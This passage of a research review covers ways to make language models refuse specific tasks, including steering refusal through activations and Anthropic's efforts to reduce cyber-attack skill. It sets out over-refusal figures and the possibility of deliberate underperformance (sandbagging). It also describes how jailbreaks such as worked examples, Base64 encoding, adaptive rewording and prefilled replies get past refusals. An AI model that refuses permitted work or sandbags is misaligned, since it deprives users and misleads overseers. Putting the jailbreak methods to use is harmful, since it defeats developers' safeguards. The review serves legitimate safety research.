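Refusals spread less well to tasks that resembled the permitted one. Detecting toxic language is a lot like judging sentiment, since both involve labelling a short text. Fine-tuned Mistral refused at most 4% of toxicity requests before such requests were added to its training data, and 81% afterwards. With DPO, the refusal rate rose from 24% to 100% at the same step.

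### Simple attacks

The researchers also tried several basic jailbreaks. One put an example request from the refused category, with its answer, before the real request. Another began with an ordinary exchange about the permitted task and then changed the subject. The table shows how often the models still refused requests from the three categories not seen in training, when summarization was the permitted task and training had covered six refused categories.

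| Method | Mistral, no attack | Mistral, worked example | Mistral, permitted task first | Granite, worked example | Granite, permitted task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 31% | 2% | 66% | 1% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 89% | See below | See below | 36% | 91% |
| DPO | 98% | 30% | 95% | 12% | 28% |
| Probe | 99% | 100% | 19% | 99% | 0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 99% | 63% | 100% | 34% | 10% |
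| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 100% | 73% | 96% | 70% | 93% |

One worked example was enough to undo much of the training. Refusals fell even more sharply for some tasks. After DPO training, Mistral refused every request to write a story when given no example, but only 3.5% when given one. Nikolić and colleagues used at least 50 examples in their study of mathematics refusals.

Worked examples barely affected the probe, but it failed when the conversation began with a permitted request. This is probably because the probe averages activations over the whole text, so a long, permitted summarization request can outweigh the short off-topic one that follows. Training the probe on longer conversations might fix this, but Yunis and colleagues did not test that.

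The paper reports that fine-tuned Mistral refused almost nothing under attack, but this seems to be because a training run failed. The attacked model scored about 0.10 on summarization, as did another run that refused almost nothing even without an attack, while the run that refused 89% scored 0.21. The Granite results are a fairer test of fine-tuning.

Circuit Breakers resisted these attacks well on Mistral but poorly on Granite. The study reports Granite's behavior without an attack only with sentiment analysis as the permitted task, so some of the low rates for summarization may reflect training that never worked well. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues also argue that models with Circuit Breakers struggle to reject requests outside an application's scope.

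Two other attacks got past nearly every method, but they may not have made the models do the refused tasks. Translating requests into Base64 brought refusals close to zero in the trained language models, but the replies were mostly generic greetings or invalid text. TAP, the adaptive rewriting attack from the mathematics study, also nearly eliminated refusals in those models. But when sentiment analysis was the permitted task, the models under this attack got every permitted question wrong, so the rewriting had probably spoiled the requests. The researchers counted refusals by looking for words such as "cannot" or "sorry" at the start of the reply, or for repeated text, and did not measure whether the attacks produced useful answers to refused requests.

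Tests like these cover only attacks that someone has thought to try. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) instead propose a guaranteed mathematical upper limit on the probability that a system will produce text outside its domain, even under attack. They report tight limits on several datasets with little effect on refusals.

### A support assistant for one router

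Suppose a company sells one model of Wi-Fi router and wants an assistant that handles only support questions about it. A customer might send three kinds of request:

- a plain off-topic request for a birthday poem
- the same request presented as support, with the customer saying that the poem is for testing whether the router's guest login page displays text properly
- a harmless borderline question about which laptop settings could make the router seem slow

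Yunis and colleagues permitted one particular sentiment task, or one kind of summarization, and checked whether the model refused other tasks of the same type that were missing from its training. The second column below gives those refusal rates on Mistral. The rest are predictions for the router assistant, since the researchers did not test an assistant like this.

| Method | Related tasks refused (sentiment, summarization) | Poem | Poem presented as support | Laptop question |
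|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 11%, 0.4% | Probably written | Probably written | Answered |
| Fine-tuning | 7%, 18% | Refused, if the training was varied | Probably written | Answered |
| DPO | 78%, 22% | Refused | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Probe | 91%, 100% | Refused as a first message | Probably refused as a first message | Probably refused |
| Circuit Breakers | 95%, 54% | Garbled reply | Probably garbled | Probably garbled |

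The study counts a high refusal rate on related tasks as a success, but for the router company some of those refusals would be mistakes. A method that rejects everything near the edge of the permitted area will stop the disguised poem but also turn away the customer with the slow laptop. Fine-tuning is likely to make the opposite mistake and answer requests it should refuse. The company would probably need to add both related requests with refusals and questions like the laptop one with proper answers to the training data. Adding refusals worked in the study, where fine-tuned Mistral refused 100% of the other sentiment tasks and 85% of the other summarization tasks once they were included. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statements, also reduces false refusals in safety training.

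Another problem with using the probe here is that support chats often start with a real question, so a customer who asked about the router and then requested a poem would probably get it without trying to trick anyone.

### What carries over to forbidding one task

One experiment comes close to a task-specific ban. Yunis and colleagues permitted six categories of task and trained Mistral to refuse two, school mathematics and working out functions. They then tested it on question answering and general requests, which were in neither group.

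| Method | Two refused categories, refused | Six permitted categories, refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70% | 10% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 1% | 28% |
| DPO | 100% | 1% | 54% |
| Probe | 100% | 19% | 91% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 10% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 100% | 7% | 54% |

For scoping, the last column should be high, so the probe and Circuit Breakers look best. A developer who wanted to forbid only the two refused categories would want it near zero, and by that standard fine-tuning is best and those two methods are worst. Fine-tuning also raised the average score on permitted tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, while Circuit Breakers left it at 0.25 and DPO lowered it slightly to 0.21.

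Even fine-tuning's over-refusal rate of 28% would be far too high for a general assistant. But the system prompt told the model to do only the six permitted tasks, and this instruction alone made it refuse 42% of other requests. A ban on one task would use a different instruction, and its training data could include ordinary conversations, so over-refusal could be much lower.

The finding that a system prompt alone is weak also applies to a model with a single forbidden task, and it matches what Nikolić and colleagues found in two of their three models. The effect of a worked example probably carries over too, because the model could do the refused categories in the attack tests well, and the same is true of a single forbidden task. Varied training data matters in both designs. A scoped model needs many kinds of refused task in its training data, while a model with a single ban needs many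 wordings of that task and harmless requests close to it.

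## Steering refusal through a model's internal activations

The probe in the scoping study read the model's internal activations, and Circuit Breakers disrupted them. Both methods rely on those activations differing between kinds of request. If the model also represents its refusal of one task separately, a developer might be able to strengthen, test or correct that refusal without changing anything else.

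### One direction for all refusals

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (4,096 numbers per token in the smallest Llama 2 model). If we picture each list as a point in space, a *direction* is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They used a *difference-in-means vector*, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

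$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the activation for request $t$ at one layer and one token position. If each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones (2, 1), then $r$ would be (3, 0), because whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. The researchers computed candidate vectors from 128 requests of each kind and kept the one that worked best on another 32 of each.

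To steer a model towards refusal, they added the vector to its activations at one layer:

$$x' = x + r$$

The researchers tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models normally answered harmless requests, but refused them once the researchers added the direction. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. After the researchers removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their other abilities.

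### A new trigger for an old mechanism?

If a single mechanism produces every refusal, training a model to refuse cooking questions may mostly teach it a new trigger for that mechanism. The model would detect the topic and then refuse as it already does when someone asks about bombs. Hiding the topic would avoid the trigger, which would explain why simple rewordings get past so many task-specific refusals. Changing the refusal of one topic might also change others.

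Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether different refusals share a mechanism. They computed a separate vector for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to missing information or ability.

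The vectors nevertheless had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test set contained 100 requests that Gemma should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that it refused half of each before steering. Steering along any of the 11 vectors raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. The wording of the refusals differed, with the vector for incomplete questions producing short expressions of confusion and the safety vectors producing warnings about harm or illegality.

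At such high refusal rates, the vectors' effects can't differ much. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found the same overall trade-off, with exceptions in other models. For example, Qwen 7B refused only about half the time with the vector for incomplete questions. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore good, though the paper's description of the vectors' effects as "nearly identical" is a little strong.

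Joad and colleagues then looked for smaller parts using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks each activation into a few *features* out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others tied to a style or subject. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that suppressing the features for one category in Gemma 2 9B selectively reduced refusals in that category. So refusal does have topic-specific parts, even if adding a whole vector doesn't reveal them.

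The shared part may not be a single direction either. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimization method instead of averages and found *cones* of directions that all control refusal:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Each $b_i$ is a refusal direction perpendicular to the others, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights is also a refusal direction. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, so finding different directions for two refusals does not prove that they work independently. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly warns against treating a separate direction as a separate mechanism.

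### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. In three open models, activations at the last token of the request mainly reflected whether it was harmful, while activations at the end of the formatting that follows the request mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the vectors for harmfulness and refusal were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

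To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal vectors, the researchers asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". The harmfulness vectors also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal vectors did, as one would expect if many triggers led to a common response.

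This separation lets researchers study how a jailbreak succeeded. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks for which the model's harmfulness signal still indicated harm.

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized added text | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Prompt templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Persuasive rewording often kept the model from detecting the harm, as the trigger hypothesis predicts. With optimized text, the model mostly detected the harm and answered anyway. A developer could address the second problem by acting directly on the harmfulness signal, but that would do little when the signal is missing. It also wouldn't help enforce a ban on cooking questions, because the trigger would have to be the topic rather than harm.

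Hiding a topic from a model probably takes more than avoiding suspicious words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tried to predict when models would refuse requests from cyber defenders. A classifier that used numerical summaries of the requests' meaning scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while keywords did barely better than chance.

### Changing one refusal changes others

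If refusals share a mechanism, training a model to stop refusing in one area should also affect its refusals in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) measured this spillover in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two open models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or a broad category called "safety", and then measured refusal rates in seven areas. The rates for three of them are below.

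| Model | Refusals removed | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67% | 94% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 6% | 64% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 10% | 36.6% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Cybersecurity | 10% | 91% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | 13% | 18.3% | 62% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals mostly left refusals in other areas intact, especially in Qwen. Removing safety refusals affected other areas much more, which is less surprising given how broad that category was. In Mistral, the areas that changed most tended to be those whose activations had overlapped most beforehand. Adding examples of refusals from the other areas to the training data restored many of the lost refusals, but not all. With one version of this method, Mistral's refusal rate on bias rose only to 56.5%.

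*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) also found that cybersecurity refusals in a large open model were partly separable from refusals in neighboring areas.

These studies weakened existing refusals, but a developer who wants to forbid a task needs to add one. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested that case in tiny two-layer models. Each model learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, working out which from four examples. The researchers then trained it to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

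The result depended on how the model had first learned the two tasks. Some models were trained on both equally often from the start, while others were trained mostly on one at first and gradually more on the other. The first group tended to use the same internal pathway for both tasks, and after being trained to refuse one, they often refused the other too, particularly early on. The second group developed more separate pathways and rarely over-refused. In both groups, refusal used the same components that had previously done the task.

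The tiny models had no earlier refusals, so this experiment cannot show whether a chat model would reuse its existing refusal mechanism. It does suggest that a refusal becomes entangled with the task it forbids, and therefore with any skill that shares the same circuitry. That would be a problem for a developer who wants to block exploit-writing but preserve debugging. The scale is also a serious limitation, since copying one of two symbols is much simpler than writing exploits or debugging.

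The evidence so far suggests that the trigger hypothesis is about half right. Chat models seem to have a shared way of refusing, which has several parts, and more specific ways of recognizing what to refuse. Hiding the topic can defeat a refusal, and so can weakening the model's response to a topic it has recognized.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A refusal can also be fragile because of where it occurs in the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defines *shallow safety alignment* as training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. One way to see this is to measure, at each token, how far the safety-trained model differs from the original:

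$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\|\; \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The value $D_t$ is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability after the request $x$ and the reply so far, $y_{<t}$. In a shallowly aligned model, it is large for the opening words and then falls. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", even the original model would probably continue with a refusal, so training needs to change little after that point. But if the reply begins in some other way, there may be nothing to stop the model from complying. Coalson and Hong's Llama 3 8B shows the same weakness. It resisted most ordinary attacks but failed when testers supplied the opening words of its reply.

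*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, and proposes having the model assess the request and reach an explicit decision before it answers. In its tests, the effect of training was spread across that assessment rather than concentrated in the first words.

A model can continue a harmful answer while still representing it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through harmful answers. Activations at these tokens indicated harm clearly, and more clearly the further the answer had gone. Activations at the answer's ordinary words gave a much weaker signal.

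*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they have to reply with a single letter. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP can therefore show that a model has knowledge without showing whether it would refuse to explain it to a user.

### Steering only when the topic comes up

Adding Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector to every request makes a model refuse nearly everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, dealt with this by adding it only when the activations match a chosen topic:

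$$h' = h + f\left(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\right) \cdot \alpha v$$

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $c$ is a *condition vector* for the topic, $v$ is the refusal vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The term $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and "sim" is cosine similarity. With an activation of (3, 4) and a condition vector of (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. If the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5, the system adds the refusal vector and keeps adding it for the rest of the reply. (In some layers, the comparison works better the other way round, with a low similarity indicating the topic.)

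This method deliberately makes the model work as the trigger hypothesis describes, with a separate condition for each topic and one refusal vector shared by all of them. The researchers first tested it with a condition for harmful requests in general, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Each table cell gives the refusal rate before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
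|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B with only its normal safety training refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering was therefore effective and selective on this test. However, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the test shows little about how the steered model treats harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

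Lee and colleagues also made conditions for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, using 700 examples of each. They could make the model refuse one topic, or combine conditions so that it refused requests on either of two topics. They could also reverse a condition so that the model refused everything except one topic. Reversing worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech was more distinct in meaning from the other categories. The assistant that must not discuss cooking would presumably have similar trouble separating cooking from nutrition or food chemistry.

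Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat, with most of that time spent searching for a suitable layer and threshold. The developer has to choose the steering strength by hand, because weak steering may do nothing and strong steering can make the text incoherent. Rules that remove some refusals while adding others can interfere with each other.

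A user could also get round the condition by wording a cooking question so that its activations fall below the threshold, in which case the model receives no steering. A lower threshold would catch more disguised questions but, like a classifier's safety margin, would also catch more innocent ones.

### What steering does to other abilities

Steering can lower the quality of answers even when it doesn't cause a refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) raised a single refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to a fixed value throughout each reply. They found the feature by looking at which features were active when the model refused one harmful request. The table covers steering at two strengths, 10 and 12, and a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The last column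 shows the success of an attack that builds up over several messages.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | School mathematics | Multi-message attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |

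At the higher strength, the model refused nearly all harmful requests but lost more than half its accuracy in mathematics. The researchers found no refusals in the knowledge and mathematics tests, so the drop in accuracy came from wrong answers. The system prompt did better against the multi-message attack and barely reduced accuracy, but it stopped fewer harmful requests sent in a single message.

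Raising a feature for Western philosophy sometimes reduced accuracy more than steering refusal did, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that holding any feature at an unnatural level can disrupt unrelated abilities. The small autoencoder may have made the damage worse, since its features may have been too coarse to isolate refusal.

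O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags a request as suspicious. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead uses a mathematical constraint intended to keep the steering from affecting harmless requests. A developer might even want the loss of accuracy, as a way to make answers worse without refusing. Anthropic later used steering vectors among the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's help with language-model development.

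### Reasoning can restore a refusal

Most of this work concerned models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, which becomes part of the text it uses to produce the final answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects steering in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused.

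Steering the model away from refusal changed at most 43% of its answers when it kept its original reasoning (39% with the vector the researchers used in their other tests). Steering changed 70% when the model had no reasoning, so the original reasoning evidently helped preserve the refusal. When the model wrote new reasoning while steered, it answered 94% of the requests. It still answered 48% of them when it kept that new reasoning but the researchers turned the steering off.

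Refusal in this model therefore depended on both its activations and its written reasoning. A vector added at one point may have less effect than expected if the reasoning favours the opposite response. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model, and their reported results are for steering it away from refusal. Written reasoning could also weaken attempts to steer a reasoning model towards refusing one task, but this would need to be tested separately.

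### Spread-out refusals are harder to correct

How a model learns to refuse also affects how well steering works. The table below comes from Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of three training methods. Each cell gives the success rate of a set of jailbreaks and direct harmful requests, followed by the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Model | Fine-tuning on plain refusals | Fine-tuning on written reasons | Preference training |
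|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3%, 59.6% | 6.7%, 42.8% | 1.2%, 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0%, 36.0% | 7.9%, 0.8% | 0%, 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4%, 62.4% | 4.3%, 24.0% | 3.8%, 32.0% |

The version of Gemma trained on written reasons looks best here, although 38.6% of a separate set of adversarial requests still succeeded against it. It also scored 40–44% on general knowledge, compared with 53–55% for the version trained on plain refusals.

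Plain refusals and preference training spread Gemma's refusal fairly evenly over the components the researchers examined, so it did not depend on one fragile part. But both versions of the model over-refused, and adjusting a single component did little to correct this. Steering whole layers worked better in Gemma, with little effect on its general knowledge.

The same kind of steering was very damaging in Llama. After training on plain refusals, the model scored 35.5% on a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score dropped to 16.5% under mild steering and to zero when the strength doubled. The preference-trained version scored only 28.5% before steering, on a four-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so it had little measured ability left to lose.

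Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied a method that disturbs a model's activations during training to make its refusals more robust. After this training, two directions in Llama 2 7B accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, up from about 54%. The researchers had instead expected refusal to spread over more directions. The model resisted attacks that used another model's refusal vector somewhat better, but it was no better at resisting attacks that used its own.

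### What outsiders cannot check

A developer with access to the activations can run the same request with and without a steering vector. If the model answers poorly with the vector and well without it, the vector caused the failure and the model still has the skill. This is stronger evidence than a successful jailbreak, which may itself reduce accuracy. Running the same test on related tasks shows how far the effect spreads.

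A model's activations can also help explain an ordinary trained refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the model refused some harmless requests even though it represented them as harmless, which suggests a fault in its response rather than in its recognition of harm. But finding a direction in the activations does not establish a cause, because the direction may only reflect the topics or wording of the examples used to compute it. The researcher has to change the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

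Customers of a closed model usually receive only its text output, so they cannot read its activations or turn off a steering vector. Even a copy of the weights might not reveal the steering, since the company can add the vector while the model runs without changing any weights. The model's reasoning is little help either, because companies do not release it unaltered, as Yang and colleagues note.

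Outsiders can still look for refused topics by asking many questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested an automated search of this kind on Tulu-3, an open model with published refusal data. The search found 83% of the topics the model had learned to refuse, while asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77%. Such a search depends on visible refusals, so it could easily miss a topic on which steering only made the answers worse.

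## Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5: reducing cyber skill in training

Refusals, classifiers and steering vectors all leave the skill in the model's weights, so a good enough jailbreak may still elicit it. A developer could avoid this by weakening the skill during training, or by never teaching it. In 2026, Anthropic described attempts at each approach for hacking skills. Outsiders can compare the models' scores, but a low score can have several causes.

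### What Anthropic disclosed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at attacking software. A week later, it released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. In the release post, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, which presumably means reducing them more than its other abilities. Anthropic did not describe its method in the post or say whether the experiment worked.

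Anthropic wrote in its July announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that it had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 in May. The wording is a little weaker in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Opus 5. It says that Anthropic did not "deliberately train" the model on such tasks and that any cyber skill probably came from general improvement.

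Opus 5's training avoided cyber tasks, but its training data probably still included a great deal of text about software flaws. The card's description of that data mentions removing duplicates and classifying text, but no filter for security material.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker first has to find a flaw, such as a program that writes past the end of a block of memory. To exploit it, the attacker then has to work out an input that uses the flaw to take control of the program. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. It was less sure that the model was a large advance in finding them, because earlier models were already good at that.

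Two of Anthropic's tests help separate these skills. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source software and no hints about where the flaws are. Causing a memory crash scores 0.2, and taking control of the program scores 1.0. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser's JavaScript engine, and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. Some of the browser's normal defenses are removed. The model gets half credit for controlling a processor register and full credit for a working exploit.

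The table combines results from the Opus 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Anthropic turned off its cyber safeguards for all of these tests.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz, any flaw found | OSS-Fuzz, full control | Firefox, at least half credit | Firefox, working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Similar to Opus 4.8 | 0 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
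| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 targets | 90.0% | 88.4% |

Anthropic concludes from both tests that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The Firefox test can't support the claim about finding flaws, because the model is given the crashes. OSS-Fuzz supports that claim, but three quite different models scored between 76.7% and 80% on it, so the test may have a practical ceiling that hides differences between them.

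The gap in exploitation is better supported. On Firefox, Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits in 250 trials and Mythos 5 produced 221, a difference far too large to be luck. The OSS-Fuzz gap of 4 to 13 is borderline, since two equally good models would split 17 successes at least that unevenly about 5% of the time. The gap was smaller on ExploitBench, a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, where Opus 5 achieved full control in 99 of 410 attempts and Mythos 5 in 132.

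The Opus 5 card reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of the model on simulated attacks against whole networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one company-network attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder one it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so getting through them may depend less on writing difficult new exploits. A model that is weak at exploit development can evidently still be dangerous to a badly defended company.

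### Opus 4.7's scores show little

If Anthropic had succeeded in reducing Opus 4.7's cyber skill, the model should have improved on Opus 4.6 in general programming but not in hacking. At first sight, the published results fit this pattern. Anthropic reported notable gains in software engineering, while *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes nearly identical cyber scores from the system card. Both models got 96% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Opus 4.7 scored 73%.

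Neither test is well suited to detecting a reduction. A score of 96% leaves almost no room for the improvement that Anthropic might have prevented, and Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated too, partly because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. The Firefox test had much more room for improvement, and Opus 4.7 did better on it than Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's figures, partial success rose from 22.8% to 45.2% (Anthropic later gave 35.2% for Opus 4.7). Working exploits rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, or from two to three in 250 trials.

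Scores for the same model also vary between reports. *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, but later in April its score was 74%. Since an unchanged model's score can differ by seven points, a one-point fall between two models isn't good evidence of reduced skill.

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is much larger, but Mythos Preview is more capable at most things. Thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's unusually high position on Anthropic's general capability index to its extra size, and notes that Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the usual trend. A smaller model would probably be worse at exploits even without training to reduce its cyber skill. The scores therefore don't show whether the intervention worked, failed, or never made it into the released model.

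### A better case for Opus 5

Opus 5 is harder to dismiss as simply a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has the same weights with more safeguards around them. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench, a programming test, and came within 0.5% of its best score on another, CursorBench. Fable 5's Frontier-Bench score may have been lowered because Opus 4.8 answered any requests that a classifier blocked. Since Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 in ordinary programming but writes far fewer working exploits, it seems to have missed some specific practice.

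Size could still be part of the reason, because exploit development takes long chains of trial and error, and a larger model may perform better over them. Anthropic says Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, when both had two hours. A later post by thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*, attributes only part of the gap to the avoided training. Measuring that part would also require knowing how much cyber practice Mythos 5 had.

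Classifiers can produce much larger differences than these. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because its classifiers pass the work to that model. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored nothing in any Firefox trial, but without them Opus 4.8 earned at least half credit in 68.8% of trials. A customer testing the public product would therefore not have detected this skill.

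Anthropic turned the classifiers off for its capability tests, so they can't explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Refusals are harder to rule out, because turning off a classifier doesn't remove refusals trained into the weights. Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, but it doesn't say that it used one for the cyber scores, and it doesn't report how often the model refused. A model that found flaws but sometimes refused to exploit them would produce the pattern in the table. Opus 5 can't have refused very often, given its 131 working exploits, and Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). Reading the transcripts of the failed attempts would probably show whether refusals contributed to the gap.

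The Opus 5 card reports a small experiment that bears directly on willingness. When the model stopped early on ExploitBench, the testing software prompted it to keep trying. This raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 possible steps, so some of the shortfall came from giving up too soon.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test is to train the same model twice, with and without the intervention, and change nothing else, so that size and general ability can't explain any difference. Training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, but a developer could split the training run in two near the end, or try the intervention on small models first.

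Both versions should also do matched tasks outside the forbidden area. For exploit writing, a good match would be tracking down a memory error in a large C++ program and repairing it, which takes similar knowledge and a similar amount of patience. Let $E$ be the score on exploits and $M$ the score on the matched tasks, with 0 for the version trained normally and 1 for the version with the intervention. The selective effect is

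$$D = (E_0 - E_1) - (M_0 - M_1)$$

In an invented example, exploits fall from 60% to 40% and repairs from 70% to 67%, so $D$ is $20 - 3$, or 17 percentage points. If repairs had also fallen by 20 points, $D$ would be zero, and the developer would only have made the model worse at programming in general. Many repeated runs would show whether 17 points is more than ordinary variation.

Even a large $D$ would not show whether the skill was missing or only suppressed, because training can teach a model to perform badly as well as to refuse. Finding out requires elicitation, and the strongest kind is fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model on a few good solutions and then tests it on new problems. If its performance jumps after far too few examples to teach the subject from scratch, the model must already have had the skill. Gradual improvement over thousands of examples suggests instead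 that the model is learning it.

#### Password-locked models

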